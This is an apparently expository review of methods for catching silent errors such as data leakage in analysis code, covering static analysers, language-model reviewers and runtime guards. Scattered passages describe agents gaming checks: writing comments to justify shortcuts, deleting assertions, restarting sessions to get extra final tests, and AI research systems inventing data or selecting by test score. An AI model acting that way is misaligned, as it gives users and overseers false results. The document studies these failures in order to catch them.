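A data leak inflates a model's score by the same amount whoever wrote the code, so silent errors in AI-written code may be no worse than those in human code. AI also makes checking cheaper. Brodeur and colleagues cite an average cost of about $365 to reproduce one study by hand at ten leading economics journals. Human reviewers often don't read the code. *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026) describes a paper that claimed 1,000 random rounds of cross-validation, but an AI reviewer read the code and found only 68 fixed splits.

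Dong (2026), in *What Moves the Ceiling on Automated Audit*, put errors into 74 small research reports. In 49 of them, the report, results file and log disagreed, and a simple program that traced each number to its source flagged all 49. In the other 25, the same wrong number appeared in all three places, and the program flagged none. An AI auditor, GPT-5.6 Terra, flagged 23 of those 25, usually by working out the answer from the code.

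The auditor did worse on data, flagging none of 20 tables with duplicated rows and none of 20 with a shuffled target column. On scientific code, it also raised many false alarms. A single reading flagged 61.7% of the faulty programs and 19.8% of the correct ones. When each program was read eight times and counted as flagged if at least one reading flagged it, the rates rose to 72.8% of the faulty programs and 36.0% of the correct ones. The table applies these rates to 1,000 scripts, of which 100 are wrong.

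| | One reading | Eight readings |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong scripts flagged | 62 | 73 |
| Correct scripts flagged | 178 | 324 |
| Wrong scripts among those not flagged | 38 of 760 (5.0%) | 27 of 603 (4.5%) |

One inexpensive reading halves the error rate among the scripts that pass, from 10% to 5%. Seven more readings barely lower it further and nearly double the number of false alarms. Someone then has to examine every flagged script, which is expensive. These figures are rough because some of the tests used to classify scripts as faulty were wrong.

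With AI, a first check therefore takes less effort, but the remaining errors are no easier to see. AI may also make errors more alike. Analysts who write their own code make different mistakes, which conflicting results can expose. If 100 analysts had given the lithium task to the baseline agent, about 99 would have ended up with the same mistake, and their agreement would have looked like confirmation.

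## Finding errors by reading the code

Some silent errors are visible in the code regardless of the data. A script that selects features before splitting the rows makes the same mistake on every table, so a program can find the mistake without running the script. Yang, Brower-Sinning and colleagues (2022) built a static analysis program of this kind in *Data Leakage in Notebooks*, and later tools have reused its engine or test data.

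### Following the data from the split to the fit

The program traces each table that a script uses for training or testing back to its source. In this example, it should give a warning:

```python
selector.fit(X)                    # combines all rows to choose columns
X_small = selector.transform(X)    # shortens each row separately
X_train, X_test, y_train, y_test = train_test_split(X_small, y)
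model.fit(X_train, y_train)
model.score(X_test, y_test)
```

The analysis depends on whether an operation combines rows. Computing a mean or fitting a selector does, so the result can contain information from all of them, whereas replacing blanks with zero treats each row separately and cannot carry information between rows. Yang and colleagues read the documentation of the common Python data libraries and labelled the functions by hand.

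In the example, `X_train` depends on `selector`, which combined all the rows of `X`, including those in `X_test`. Information from the test rows has therefore reached the training data, and the program reports this as preprocessing leakage. It also reports overlap leakage when the training and test tables share rows, and multi-test leakage when a script repeatedly evaluates models on the same rows and has no other test data.

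The program never opens the table, so it can only infer from the code which variables share rows. It normally assumes that two tables taken from one source have no rows in common. For example, the slices `rows[:100]` and `rows[50:]` share 50 rows, but the program treats them as separate. Yang and colleagues accepted this because such mistakes are rare and a stricter rule would raise more false alarms.

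Researchers tested the program on 100 randomly chosen public notebooks, which are documents that mix code with its output. One researcher labelled the leaks by hand, and a second helped settle cases where the labels differed from the program's output. The program could read 94 of the notebooks. It checked each for three kinds of leakage, and 262 of the 282 results were correct, an accuracy of 92.9%.

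That figure overstates how well the program finds leaks, because 223 of the 282 cases had none. A program that never gave a warning would have been right 79% of the time. The real program found 40 of the 59 leaks, a recall of 67.8%, and raised one false alarm, a precision of 97.6%. Six of the 19 leaks it missed involved libraries it did not support. The researchers also had to correct errors in the manual labels for seven notebooks.

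Yang and colleagues then ran the program on 107,603 notebooks from GitHub, and it reported leakage in 29.6% of them. The rate was 33.0% in course assignments and 16.2% in tutorials. A notebook with leakage can still have correct results, because scaling, one of the most common sources of preprocessing leakage, is usually harmless.

### Tracking row numbers and column types

A more exact method records which rows each table came from. *An Abstract Interpretation-Based Data Leakage Static Analysis* (Drobnjaković, Subotić and Urban, 2024) bases this method on a strict definition of leakage-free code, in which changing one row of the input may change the training data or the test data, but never both.

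Suppose a column holds the values 3, 9, 9 and 9, and a script rescales it to run from 0 to 1 before using the first two rows for training and the last two for testing. The training values are 0 and 1, and both test values are 1. If the first value changes from 3 to 9, the column becomes constant and all four rescaled values become 0. Changing one row has changed both sets, so there is a leak. If the script splits first, the same change affects only the training values.

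The program records each table's source file, its range of row numbers, and whether an earlier step combined rows. It does not try every possible change. A script passes if the training and test ranges don't overlap and no step combined rows before the split. This catches the overlap between the slices `rows[:100]` and `rows[50:]`. However, it would wrongly flag a script that trains on even-numbered rows and tests on odd-numbered ones, because the ranges overlap although the rows do not.

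Drobnjaković and colleagues prove that a script that passes their program's check has no leak under their definition. The proof assumes that the program identifies every function that combines rows, and it covers a small model language rather than all of Python. On 2,111 Kaggle notebooks, the program raised 27 alarms. Four data scientists at Microsoft judged 25 of them to be real leaks, a precision of 93%, but nobody counted the leaks the program missed.

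Yang and colleagues' program reported preprocessing leakage in about 56% of notebooks from two popular Kaggle competitions, while Drobnjaković and colleagues' program found it in only five of 2,111 Kaggle notebooks. Yang and colleagues had picked competitions that require a lot of preprocessing, and their program counts many operations that combine rows, whereas the other mainly looks for normalisation. A leakage rate is therefore hard to interpret without knowing the rule used to detect leakage.

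LeakageDetector 2.0, an editor extension by Truong and colleagues, makes Yang and colleagues' program easier to use. It highlights the faulty line and offers a repair, such as moving the split above the preprocessing. Truong and colleagues relied on the earlier accuracy figures instead of measuring the extension's accuracy separately. They tried the extension on 31 files and with three students, so there is little evidence on how well the repairs work.

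The automatic repair for multi-test leakage inserts a call to a function named `load_test_data()`, but the analyst has to supply new test rows for it to load. Making the function read the old test file again would probably silence the warning without removing the leak, since the program does not detect that two separately loaded tables hold the same rows.

Static analysis can find other errors by giving columns more informative types. *Pyra* (Dolcetti, Arceri and colleagues, 2026) describes a program that records, for example, that dividing one column by another produces a column of ratios, and warns if the script takes an ordinary average of them. If one program runs twice as fast as before and another half as fast, the ratios are 2 and 0.5. Their ordinary average, 1.25, suggests an overall gain, but their geometric mean is 1, which indicates no overall change.

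Pyra has 16 kinds of warning, some of which are only suggestions. One appears when the rows have not been shuffled. Shuffling is sensible for a table sorted by outcome, but shuffling daily sales before a split would mix past and future.

### Questions written by a large model and answered by a small one

Hand-written rules are precise, but someone has to maintain them. Samsonau notes that one earlier checker for machine-learning code stopped working when the software it depended on changed, and that another lost its maintainer after he graduated. In scicode-lint, each rule is instead a plain-English question that a language model answers.

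Two large models, Claude Opus 4.6 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, write and check the questions in advance. When a researcher scans a file, Qwen3-8B, a small model that runs on a single workstation graphics card, reads the code and answers each question with yes or no. The code never has to leave the researcher's computer. A scan takes between one and two and a half minutes for files of up to about 1,000 lines.

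Each of the 66 patterns has a question, references to documentation, and at least three test files with the error and three without. The scaling question is whether the code computes means or similar statistics from data that include test rows. It also lists exceptions, such as statistics loaded from a settings file.

Another exception covers code whose comments state that the choice is intentional. This reduces false alarms on code written by careful people, but it is risky for generated code, because language models readily write comments that justify a shortcut. GPT-4.1-mini did so in the ventilator task.

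On the patterns' own test files, scicode-lint was right 97.7% of the time. This resembles a score on training data, since Samsonau used these files to improve the questions. The other tests are harder:

| Code tested | Judge | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 generated scripts with 148 planted errors | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 58% | 85% |
| Labelled notebooks, preprocessing leakage | People | 65% | 100% |
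| Labelled notebooks, multi-test leakage | People | 80% | 18% |
| 38 papers, used to improve the questions | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 62% | not measured |
| 35 further papers, used only for testing | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 54% | not measured |

Only the notebook labels came from people. Yang and colleagues made them, so they allow a rough comparison with that team's older program. The sample had 20 notebooks with preprocessing leakage. At 65% precision, the small model would need about 31 warnings to find all 20, and 11 of them would be false. The older program reported 15 notebooks and was almost never wrong. The small model therefore finds more preprocessing leakage but raises many more false alarms. It found none of the overlap leakage in the notebooks.

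Claude Sonnet 4.6 judged the warnings on code from published papers. It had helped to build the patterns, and it saw the flagged code along with the small model's explanation, which may have influenced it. Samsonau counted its uncertain verdicts as false alarms, which lowers the measured precision. No person checked the verdicts, and errors in them could make the precision look too high or too low. The difference between 62% and 54% is small enough to be due to chance.

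Precision was lowest for the most serious errors. Samsonau classes leakage and some training faults as critical, and the judge confirmed only 5 of 21 such warnings (24%) in the first set of papers. With so few warnings, the true share could be from about 8 to 47%. The judge confirmed around 70% of warnings about less serious patterns, but some of these faults are not silent, such as a missing setting that makes a saved model fail to load on a computer without a graphics card. So the finding that 24 of 32 papers had at least one confirmed problem doesn't mean that three quarters of them reported wrong results.

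Improving the questions removed many false alarms, but it also meant that fewer real problems were found. Over three rounds of revision, false alarms on the first set of papers fell from 408 to 45, while confirmed problems fell from 116 to 85, a drop of about a quarter.

### Why a good detector can give many false warnings

The share of warnings that are right depends on how common errors are, as well as on the detector. Suppose 5% of files contain an error, and a detector flags 85% of those files and 5% of the correct ones. The recall is the one that scicode-lint reached on generated scripts, while the other two figures are assumptions. Among 1,000 files:

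| | Files | Flagged | Not flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| With an error | 50 | 42.5 | 7.5 |
| Correct | 950 | 47.5 | 902.5 |
| All | 1,000 | 90 | 910 |

Only 42.5 of the 90 warnings are right, or 47%. The detector makes a mistake on just 5% of correct files, but there are 19 times as many correct files as faulty ones. In general,

```
precision = r · b / (r · b + f · (1 − b))
```

where r is the recall, f is the share of correct files that the detector flags, and b is the share of files with an error, called the base rate. The next table gives the precision of a detector with 85% recall.

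| Files with an error | 5% of correct files flagged | 1% of correct files flagged |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 15% | 46% |
| 5% | 47% | 82% |
| 20% | 81% | 96% |
| 50% | 94% | 99% |

Results on a test set with equal numbers of faulty and correct files are a poor guide to ordinary use. A detector with 94% precision on such a set can be wrong in most of its warnings where errors are rare. Yang and colleagues' program had a precision of 97.6% in a sample where 21% of the possible leaks were real. If only 1% had been real, the same recall and false-alarm rate would have given a precision of about 60%.

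The papers that scicode-lint scanned show the same effect. The first set had 119 files, so asking all 66 questions about each would produce 7,854 answers. The judge confirmed 85 of the small model's 137 warnings and did not confirm the other 52. The model therefore gave a false alarm on about 0.7% of the questions where no error was present, but 38% of its warnings were unconfirmed.

A detector with 47% precision can still be useful to a person. In the example with 1,000 files, a reviewer who reads the 90 flagged files will see 42 or 43 of the 50 faulty ones, and only 0.8% of the unread files will contain an error, compared with 5% of all the files. The same precision is a bigger problem for an agent that corrects its code automatically. Samsonau designed scicode-lint's output so that coding agents can act on it, but if an agent acted on every warning in this example, more than half of its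 changes would be to correct code.

### Language models as reviewers

A simpler approach is to give a language model the whole script and ask what is wrong with it. Kumar, Lones and colleagues (*Navigating Pitfalls*, 2025) tested this with 20 short machine-learning scripts, each containing one known fault. They asked three open models and GitHub Copilot, which then used OpenAI's GPT-4, to list the issues in each script. On average, the models found the fault in 38% of attempts. Copilot did best, at 50%.

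| Fault in the script | Copilot | Best open model | Average of all four |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy as the only metric for a rare outcome | 100% | 96% | 90% |
| Several models scored on the same test data | 100% | 88% | 89% |
| Time order ignored | 100% | 44% | 44% |
| Scaling before the split | 100% | 12% | 31% |
| Selecting features before the split | 0% | 12% | 3% |
| Filling in missing values before the split | 0% | 12% | 3% |
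| Adding artificial rows before the split | 0% | 8% | 3% |
| Same patients in training and test data | 0% | 8% | 2% |

Copilot always flagged scaling done before the data was split, but it never flagged feature selection done before the split, which was far more harmful in the noise script. Both errors consist of fitting a step on all the rows instead of only the training rows. The models seem to have matched familiar textbook examples without applying the rule behind them.

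In the script with repeated patients, models often advised removing the `patient_id` column from the features because it was not informative. That advice is reasonable on its own, but it does not fix the leak. An analyst who deleted the column altogether would also lose the information needed to keep all of a patient's records on the same side of the split.

Kumar and colleagues used one script per fault, so the percentages measure how consistently a model found the fault in that one script. They did not count false alarms, so a model that output the same long list of possible problems for every script would have scored very well. The models tested are also far behind today's, so their low recall is a poor guide to what a current model can do.

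Newer models did better in an April 2026 case study, *Can Large Language Models Detect Methodological Flaws?* (Varga, 2026). Varga gave six models a published paper on recognising gestures from a drone, which reported about 99% accuracy on data from six people. All six models, including GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3.0 Pro, concluded that the training and test data were not independent, most likely because both contained frames of the same people.

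The paper contains strong evidence for this conclusion. The study used 90% of the data for training and 10% for testing. If the six people contributed similar amounts, each supplied about 17%, so the test set could not hold all of one person's data. The accuracy curves for the two sets were also nearly identical. But the models had only the paper, so neither they nor Varga could confirm from the code how the frames were split.

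The study is weak evidence about reviewing in general. Varga asked the models whether the results were free from leakage and pointed them to the evaluation procedure and the curves. The study included no sound paper for comparison, so a model that always answered "leakage" would have passed. The six models' agreement is also weaker evidence than six independent opinions, because language models tend to make the same mistakes.

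False alarms matter as much here as they do for simpler detectors. If 5% of programs were faulty, only 14% of warnings would be correct at the rates Dong measured for a single reading by GPT-5.6 Terra.

### A reviewer inside the agent

A data-analysis agent can also have its code reviewed before each run. *MLE-STAR* (Nam, Yoon and colleagues, 2025) describes an agent from Google and the Korean university KAIST that enters prediction competitions. Before running a script, the agent extracts the data-preparation code and has a language model check it for leakage. If the model finds a leak, it rewrites that code, and the agent puts the new version back into the script.

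The paper illustrates the benefit with one competition, in which the agent ran without the checker. As the agent revised its script, the results moved in opposite directions:

| | Before revision | After revision |
|---|---|---|
| Validation accuracy | 81.9% | 86.8% |
| Test accuracy | 80.3% | 73.4% |

The agent had built features from the target column, which the competition's test file does not contain. The revision raised the validation score, so the agent kept it, but the gap between the validation and test scores grew from under 2 points to more than 13. Judged by the validation score alone, the revision would have looked like a success.

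This example shows how much damage a missed leak can do, but not how often the checker catches one. Nam and colleagues do not report the checker's precision or recall, or the scores for the same competition with it switched on. In another example, the checker corrected a script that filled in missing values with medians computed from the training and test data together, which is usually a minor fault. The checker also examines only the data preparation, so it would miss a leak later in the script, such as choosing the final model by its test score.

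### Auditing the paper, the logs and the code

Reviewers of research often get only the finished paper. Luo and colleagues, who found made-up data and selection by test score in experiments on two AI research systems, also measured how much an automatic auditor's accuracy improves when it sees more than the paper. They collected 200 projects for each of four faults, half with the fault and half without. The auditor, Gemini 2.5 Flash, first saw only the paper, then the paper with the code and the logs of the whole process. This table shows its accuracy; guessing would score 50%.

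| Fault | Paper alone | Paper, logs and code |
|---|---|---|
| Favourable choice of benchmark | 57.5% | 72.5% |
| Leakage | 45.5% | 80.0% |
| Misuse of metrics | 49.0% | 73.5% |
| Selection by test score | 53.5% | 70.0% |
| All | 51.4% | 74.0% |

Given only the paper, the auditor did no better than chance. This is compatible with Varga's study, because the gesture paper described its split and printed the suspicious curves, whereas a paper by an AI research system may contain no trace of what the code did. Adding the logs and code improved detection of leakage the most, which makes sense because a faulty split is visible in the code. The published figures cover the logs and code only in combination, so we cannot tell from them how much each one helped.

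The gain may be smaller for real faults. Leakage and misuse of metrics were rare in the original projects, so Luo and colleagues inserted them by hand and changed the logs to match. An inserted error can be easier to spot than one that arose naturally. The auditor also received instructions written for the particular fault it was looking for. But Gemini 2.5 Flash is an older, fairly small model, and a current one might do better.

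Even with everything available, the auditor found only 78.3% of the real faults and flagged 30% of the projects that did not have the fault in question. At those rates, if 5% of projects had a given fault, only about 12% of the warnings about it would be right. If a journal checked for all four faults and the false alarms were independent, a project with none of the faults would have a 77% chance of getting at least one warning.

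## Finding and preventing errors when the code runs

A static detector works from the code alone, so it cannot determine whether a filter matches any rows or whether two tables share a patient. Running the code can answer such questions, especially on data altered in a known way. Several of these checks take only a few lines of code.

### Shuffling the target

Shuffling the target column breaks every real connection between the features and the target. A sound pipeline should then do no better than chance, so a clearly higher score points to a fault. *Model validation in machine learning* advises shuffling first and then rerunning the entire analysis, including preprocessing and feature selection:

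```python
shuffled = df.copy()
shuffled["left"] = rng.permutation(df["left"])
print(run_pipeline(shuffled))   # AUC, which should be about 0.5
```

Here `run_pipeline` stands for the complete script, from the raw table to the AUC. Accuracy is less suitable than AUC because it can be well above 50% on shuffled labels when most customers stay.

The shuffle check exposes faults in which the code itself uses the target. Suppose a script encodes customer IDs by their average target on the whole table, and every ID is unique. After the shuffle, the script recomputes the averages from the shuffled targets, so each test row's feature still contains that row's own target. The AUC is 1 both before and after the shuffle.

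Shuffling the outcome labels does not detect leakage from a column recorded after the outcome, because the column's values were in the table before the script ran. It gives each patient someone else's diagnosis but leaves the column of blood pressure drugs unchanged. The drugs no longer match the diagnoses, so the column's AUC falls from 0.89 to 0.5 and the leaky pipeline passes the test.

| Fault | Score on shuffled labels | Reason |
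|---|---|---|
| Selecting features on all rows | Above chance | The selector finds new chance correlations |
| Encoding a category by its average target on all rows | Above chance | The encoding contains the shuffled targets |
| Reporting the best of many test scores | Above chance | The luckiest model still wins |
| Same patients in training and test data | Chance | One patient's scans now have conflicting labels |
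| Column recorded after the outcome | Chance | The column no longer matches the target |

An analyst can adapt the check to shared patients by shuffling diagnoses between patients, so that all scans of one patient share a label. A model that recognises patients will still beat chance after this shuffle. *Model validation in machine learning* suggests finding this fault another way, by repeating the evaluation with whole patients or hospitals held out. A marked drop in the score means the original split tested an easier problem.

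*PRAISE* (2026), a workflow for scientists who do not program, shuffles the training labels and retrains the model. This test can miss a leak if an earlier step has already used the true labels. In the noise script, for example, shuffling `y` between the feature selection and the cross-validation would give a score near 0.5, because the 20 selected features correlate only with the original labels.

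The same problem affects an example that Korkmaz (2026) gives in *bioLeak*, a software package that audits models for leakage. Adding each person's average outcome as a feature raised the AUC from 0.54 to 0.92, even though the split kept each person's rows together. The code computed that feature before fitting the model, so retraining on shuffled labels would reveal the leak only if the labels were shuffled before the feature was computed.

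The package also offers a faster test, which keeps the fitted model's predictions and shuffles only the labels used to score them. This shows whether the predictions are related to the labels, but both good and leaky models produce predictions that are.

One shuffle is not enough on a small table. With 50 positive and 50 negative test rows, chance typically moves the AUC by about 0.06, so a score of 0.56 could easily be due to chance. Averaging 20 shuffles reduces the uncertainty to about 0.01.

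To detect columns recorded after the outcome, Korkmaz's package has a separate scan that flags any feature whose association with the target scores at least 0.90. If that score is an AUC, the scan would miss the drug column, whose AUC is 0.89. A lower threshold would catch it but would also flag more legitimate features.

### Deleting the future

In data with a time order, an analyst can delete every row after a chosen date, rebuild the features and compare their values for that date. A feature that changes must have used later rows. This misses an average that includes today's sales, because today's row is still in the table. The code below therefore also blanks today's sales, which the shop does not know when it makes the prediction:

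```python
day = pd.Timestamp("2026-06-30")
early = sales[sales["date"] <= day].copy()
early["units"] = early["units"].where(early["date"] < day)   # blanks today's sales

full, cut = add_features(sales), add_features(early)
for name in feature_names:
    a = full.loc[full["date"] == day, name]
    b = cut.loc[cut["date"] == day, name]
    if not a.equals(b):
        print(name, "uses information from after the prediction")
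```

The two versions of the check give different results for the three rolling averages described earlier:

| Seven-day average | Later rows deleted | Today's sales blanked too |
|---|---|---|
| Centred on today | Changes | Changes |
| Ends today | Stays the same | Changes |
| Ends yesterday | Stays the same | Stays the same |

The date cut can also catch a column recorded after the outcome, provided the script builds it from dated records. If a bank counts phone calls from a call log, deleting all calls after the loan application changes the count for customers whom debt collectors phoned later. If the table holds only the finished count, the cut misses the error because there are no dated calls to delete. A change also doesn't show how much harm a feature does. If the script scales a feature by the average of all rows, the cut changes every value, but this scaling is usually harmless.

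*Harness-Aware Self-Evolving* (2026) applies this check to formulas that language models write for predicting share prices. It generates artificial prices, alters every row after a test date and requires the earlier outputs to stay identical. It also cuts the data at several dates, partly to catch indexing mistakes. In Python, for example, position −1 means the last item of a list, so a formula that looks one day back from day 0 reads the final day's price.

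Passing the check does not prove that a feature is safe. Fonseca (2026), in *Look-Ahead-Freedom as Temporal Non-Interference*, tested a detector that changes future data and reruns the pipeline. It missed 18 of 33 planted leaks, though it raised no false alarms on 20 sound pipelines. Fonseca designed the leaks to be hard to find, so the miss rate is not an estimate for ordinary code. The leaks escaped for three reasons:

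- Some affected only dates that the detector did not test. If a leak affects one day in 30, a single random date misses it 97% of the time, but 100 random dates find it with a probability of 97%.
- In others, the change to the future data was too small to alter a yes-or-no decision.
- Some future values had an earlier date attached. A company may correct its January profit in March, for example, and a table that stores the corrected figure under January keeps it when someone deletes the later rows.

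Fonseca proves that no program can certify every pipeline as free of such leaks if the data can determine when a value becomes available. Certification is possible when a fixed schedule determines when values become available. Fonseca's checker for that case found all 33 leaks without running the pipelines, but it also rejected 15 of the 20 sound pipelines.

### Data with a known answer

Analysts seldom know the right answer for real data, but they can generate data for which they do. The code below simulates 1,000 studies, each with ten patients and 100 blood pressure readings per patient. In each study, five patients take a drug that has no effect.

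```python
patient = np.repeat(np.arange(10), 100)
drug = (patient < 5).astype(int)
significant = 0
for _ in range(1000):
    usual = rng.normal(120, 8.2, 10)[patient]        # each patient's usual level
    pressure = usual + rng.normal(0, 12.5, 1000)     # the drug adds nothing
    significant += analyse(patient, drug, pressure) < 0.05
print(significant / 1000)                            # should be about 0.05
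```

`analyse`, the script under test, returns a p-value. It finds a false effect in about 5% of the invented studies if it averages each patient's readings before comparing the groups, and in about 72% if it treats the readings as independent. Running it on only one study would prove little, because a sound analysis also sometimes finds a false effect.

The analyst can also add an effect of known size to the data and check whether the script recovers it. Flipping a known share of the labels, as Luo and colleagues did, limits the accuracy a methodologically sound script can reach.

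A test on generated data can catch an error only if the data contain the conditions that expose it. If every invented order has one item line, a join that multiplies rows on real orders will still give the right total in the test. On the datasets with no real signal in Korkmaz's simulations, the fast version of the shuffle test flagged 92 to 99% of those with a feature made from average outcomes. But it flagged a leak of future measurements no more often than it flagged clean data, because those measurements were unrelated to the outcome. Detecting that leak requires generated data in which the future measurements predict the outcome.

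### Checks around a join

Joins are easier to check than models because the analyst often knows how many rows should come out. In pandas, the `validate` option stops the script if a key occurs more often than it should, and `indicator` adds a column that shows which rows found a match:

```python
# stops: order 2 occurs three times in the item lines
lines = orders.merge(items, on="order_id", validate="one_to_one")

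# stops if a customer disappears, repeats, or too few of them find a match
table = customers.merge(order_counts, on="customer_id", how="left",
                        validate="one_to_one", indicator=True)
assert len(table) == len(customers)
assert (table["_merge"] == "both").mean() > 0.6
```

Checking the row count would catch an inner join that drops 300 of 1,000 customers. Checking the match rate would catch the mismatched keys "17" and "17.0", which leave every customer in the table but match none of them to an order. Someone who knows that about 70% of customers order in a typical month has to set the threshold of 0.6.

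None of these checks catches a join on the wrong key, such as client numbers joined to account numbers, if the values happen to match. The first line would also stop a legitimate join that lists every item in an order, so the author has to state which kind of join the task needs.

These checks turn a silent error into a crash, which an agent can react to. The agent may still remove the crash in the wrong way, for example by deleting the assertion or by keeping only the first item line of each order, so someone should confirm that the final script contains the original checks.

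### Data that the code's author never had

An analyst can also set some rows aside before an agent starts work, keep them in a file the agent cannot open, and run the finished script on them once. The score on these rows is not inflated by picking the version with the best test score. The check also exposes feature selection or target encoding that used the agent's own test rows, as well as scripts that replaced the real data with invented data, since a model fitted to invented data is unlikely to do well on real rows.

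The new rows must contain only what would be known at the time of prediction. The leak remains if a hospital extracts them from the same finished records, because the drug column is already filled in. If the hospital instead saves each patient's record before the diagnosis and adds the diagnosis later, the column is empty when the model makes its prediction, and the score drops.

The number of rows limits how small a leak such a test can detect. At 80% accuracy, the standard error on 100 rows is 4 percentage points, so the test can detect a leak that added ten points but not one that added two. Detecting a two-point difference takes about 1,600 rows, where the standard error is 1 point.

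### A runtime that checks each operation

The checks so far depend on someone remembering to use them. After auditing silent failures in the agent DS-STAR, Yan and colleagues built the RADAR runtime, which makes some of these checks automatic. The runtime is the software that carries out the agent's operations, and it can refuse an operation before running it.

The agent submits its work as operations of eight types, each with named inputs and arguments. For example, Scan loads a table, Probe inspects a column, Query runs a database query, Python runs ordinary code, and Answer submits the result. The runtime records the results of each operation, such as column names, row counts and column values, and compares later operations with these records.

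Suppose the agent wants to select the rows where the country is "United States". The runtime rejects this value only if Probe has listed every value in the column and "United States" is not among them. It considers a list complete when

```
0 < d ≤ limit   and   the list contains exactly d values, all different
```

where d is the number of different values in the column, not counting blanks. If the complete list is "USA" and "Canada", the runtime rejects the filter and returns the two values so that the agent can correct it. If the agent has seen only the first 20 rows, "United States" might occur further down, so the runtime lets the query run.

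This rule covers filters that require a column to equal a value. A filter that excludes "United States", and so removes nobody from the table, would pass it.

Other rules reject column names that do not exist and joins that do not specify how to match rows. The join rule stopped the agent from combining two top-five lists into 25 rows, and the agent then paired the entries by rank. When a filter or join returns no rows, the runtime reports the values and keys involved but does not reject the result, because zero can be the right answer.

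Yan and colleagues compared RADAR with DS-STAR on the same 1,054 tasks, using the same language model:

| | DS-STAR | RADAR |
|---|---|---|
| Silent errors | 405 | 289 |
| Tasks with no answer delivered | 84 | 24 |
| Silent errors as a share of delivered answers | 41.8% | 28.1% |
| Wrong scope or selection | 17.6% | 15.6% |
| Wrong transformation | 12.4% | 3.7% |

The last two rows are also shares of delivered answers. They imply that transformation errors fell from about 120 to 38, which accounts for roughly 70% of the total improvement.

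Scope errors fell only from about 171 to 161. The runtime checks whether an operation conflicts with the data, but not whether the model interpreted the question correctly. If a request means the last fiscal quarter and the agent selects the last calendar quarter, the runtime finds no conflict because all the dates exist. If the agent omits the filter that excludes trial accounts, the runtime has no filter value to check.

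The runtime's checks account for only part of the difference between the two agents. When Yan and colleagues removed the checks, silent errors rose from 289 to 377. The runtime also starts with an exploration step, in which it finds relevant tables and passages and records how much of each file it has inspected. Removing this step but keeping the checks raised silent errors from 289 to 409, so reading the right data first mattered at least as much as rejecting bad operations.

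RADAR also cost less on KramaBench, at $1.16 for the whole set of tasks compared with $3.47 for DS-STAR. On DABStep, its accuracy fell from 86.1% to 80.6% on the easy tasks but rose from 22.8% to 47.1% on the hard ones.

### An interface that refuses invalid steps

RADAR checks individual operations on data. The programming interface by Roth instead controls the order of the steps in a machine-learning analysis:

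```python
s = ml.split(df, target="left", seed=42)
model = ml.fit(s.train, "left", algorithm="rf", seed=42)
ml.evaluate(model, s.valid)               # allowed as often as needed

final = ml.fit(s.dev, "left", algorithm="rf", seed=42)
ml.assess(final, test=s.test)             # allowed once
ml.assess(final, test=s.test)             # PartitionError
```

`split` divides the table into training, validation and test data, computes a fingerprint from the contents of each part, and stores it in a register. `s.dev` combines the training and validation data. `fit` accepts only data with a registered fingerprint and rejects the test data. `evaluate` also rejects the test data, so an analyst has to compare models on the validation data. After the first call to `assess`, the register marks the test data as used and blocks a second final test, even of a different model.

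The interface also refuses to prepare data before the split, although by Roth's measurements the limit on final tests matters far more.

Roth lists several ways around the rules:

- **Features made before the split.** `split` accepts any table, so a script can encode customer IDs by their average target first and split afterwards. The interface then registers the leaky column along with the rest.
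- **A second split.** Splitting the same table with a new random seed gives new fingerprints and therefore another final test.
- **A restart.** The register lasts only as long as the Python session.
- **Unusual columns.** The interface cannot compute fingerprints for some types of column and lets those tables through without a warning.
- **An off switch.** One setting turns off all the rules.

The interface can miss feature selection done before the split, just as it can miss target encoding. Roth lists this among the workflows that the interface rejects, but it will probably not reject a script that selects features with another library and passes the smaller table to `split`.

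Restarts are a particular problem with agents, because many start a new session for each script. An agent could run 50 scripts, use the one final test allowed in each, and report the best result. To fix this, Roth proposes a register that persists across sessions, but the interface does not yet have one.

Nobody has tested whether people or language models make fewer mistakes with the interface. Roth suggests an experiment with about 25 students in each of two groups, one using the interface and the other scikit-learn. If the error rates were the same, the rules would be correct but of little practical use.

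### Warnings, permission and withheld answers

A check helps only if something happens when it fails. *Invariant-Aware Harness Enforcement to Protect LLM Agents from Silent API Failures* (Dip, Ouyang and Motlhabi, 2026) compared ways of acting on a failed check. The agents queried online services for the number of records that met two or three conditions, rather than working with tables in Python. Faults in the services made some counts wrong without producing an error message.

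Their system, SilentGuard, sends two extra queries to the service and tests whether

```
count(A and B) + count(A and not B) = count(A)
```

Suppose a catalogue has 120 lung samples, 50 of them from women. If the service ignores the condition on sex, it returns 120 for women and 120 for everyone else. These counts add up to 240 instead of 120, so at least one must be wrong. This check doesn't require knowing the correct count for either group.

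When the check fails twice, SilentGuard withholds the count and accepts only a count that has passed. If the agent keeps submitting another number, the system answers that the count cannot be determined. Dip and colleagues compared this with weaker responses, using seven open models:

| Response | Wrong answers, faulty service | Correct answers, faulty service | Correct answers, sound service |
|---|---|---|---|
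| None | 74.0% | 16.4% | 84.9% |
| Permission to answer "cannot be determined" | 73.3% | 16.4% | 86.1% |
| Warning | 70.1% | not given | 86.3% |
| Warning and permission | 18.2% | 5.0% | 83.5% |
| SilentGuard | 1.7% | 2.4% | 84.9% |

A warning alone hardly helped. It lowered the agents' stated confidence, and 40% of the wrong answers mentioned it, but the agents still gave the number. Permission without evidence changed nothing either, because a wrong count looks normal. The combination worked on average, but the share of wrong answers still ranged from 0 to 59% depending on the model. With SilentGuard, no model gave more than 4% wrong answers.

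SilentGuard's drawback is that it mostly blocks answers instead of correcting them. On a faulty service, correct answers fell from 16.4% to 2.4%, and in 95.8% of runs the user got no number. How much this matters depends on how common faults are. If a quarter of tasks had a fault, agents using SilentGuard would answer 67% of all tasks, and 3.3% of those answers would be wrong. Without it, they would answer 90%, and 24.6% of those answers would be wrong.

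Stronger models also needed more than a warning. Without any guard, GPT-5.6 Sol gave wrong answers in 89.4% of runs with a fault. A warning with permission reduced this to 2.3%, but GPT-5.6 Terra and Luna still gave wrong answers in 35.9% and 45.1% of runs. It also made the three models too cautious. Their average accuracy on a sound service fell from 92.1% to 78.7%, compared with 98.1% with SilentGuard.

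SilentGuard is weaker against faults it was not designed for. On six new kinds of fault, tested without a language model, wrong answers fell from 61.1% to 24.5% and correct answers from 38.9% to 19.0%. One was a join that counted some records twice, which the check caught in only 15 of 36 tasks. If a fault doubles every count, both sides of the equation it tests double, so the check passes.

The equation also works for a database table, but the check needs a third count for rows where the country is blank. In SQL, the usual database language, a blank country satisfies neither "equals USA" nor "does not equal USA", so the first two counts can fall short of the total even when nothing is wrong.

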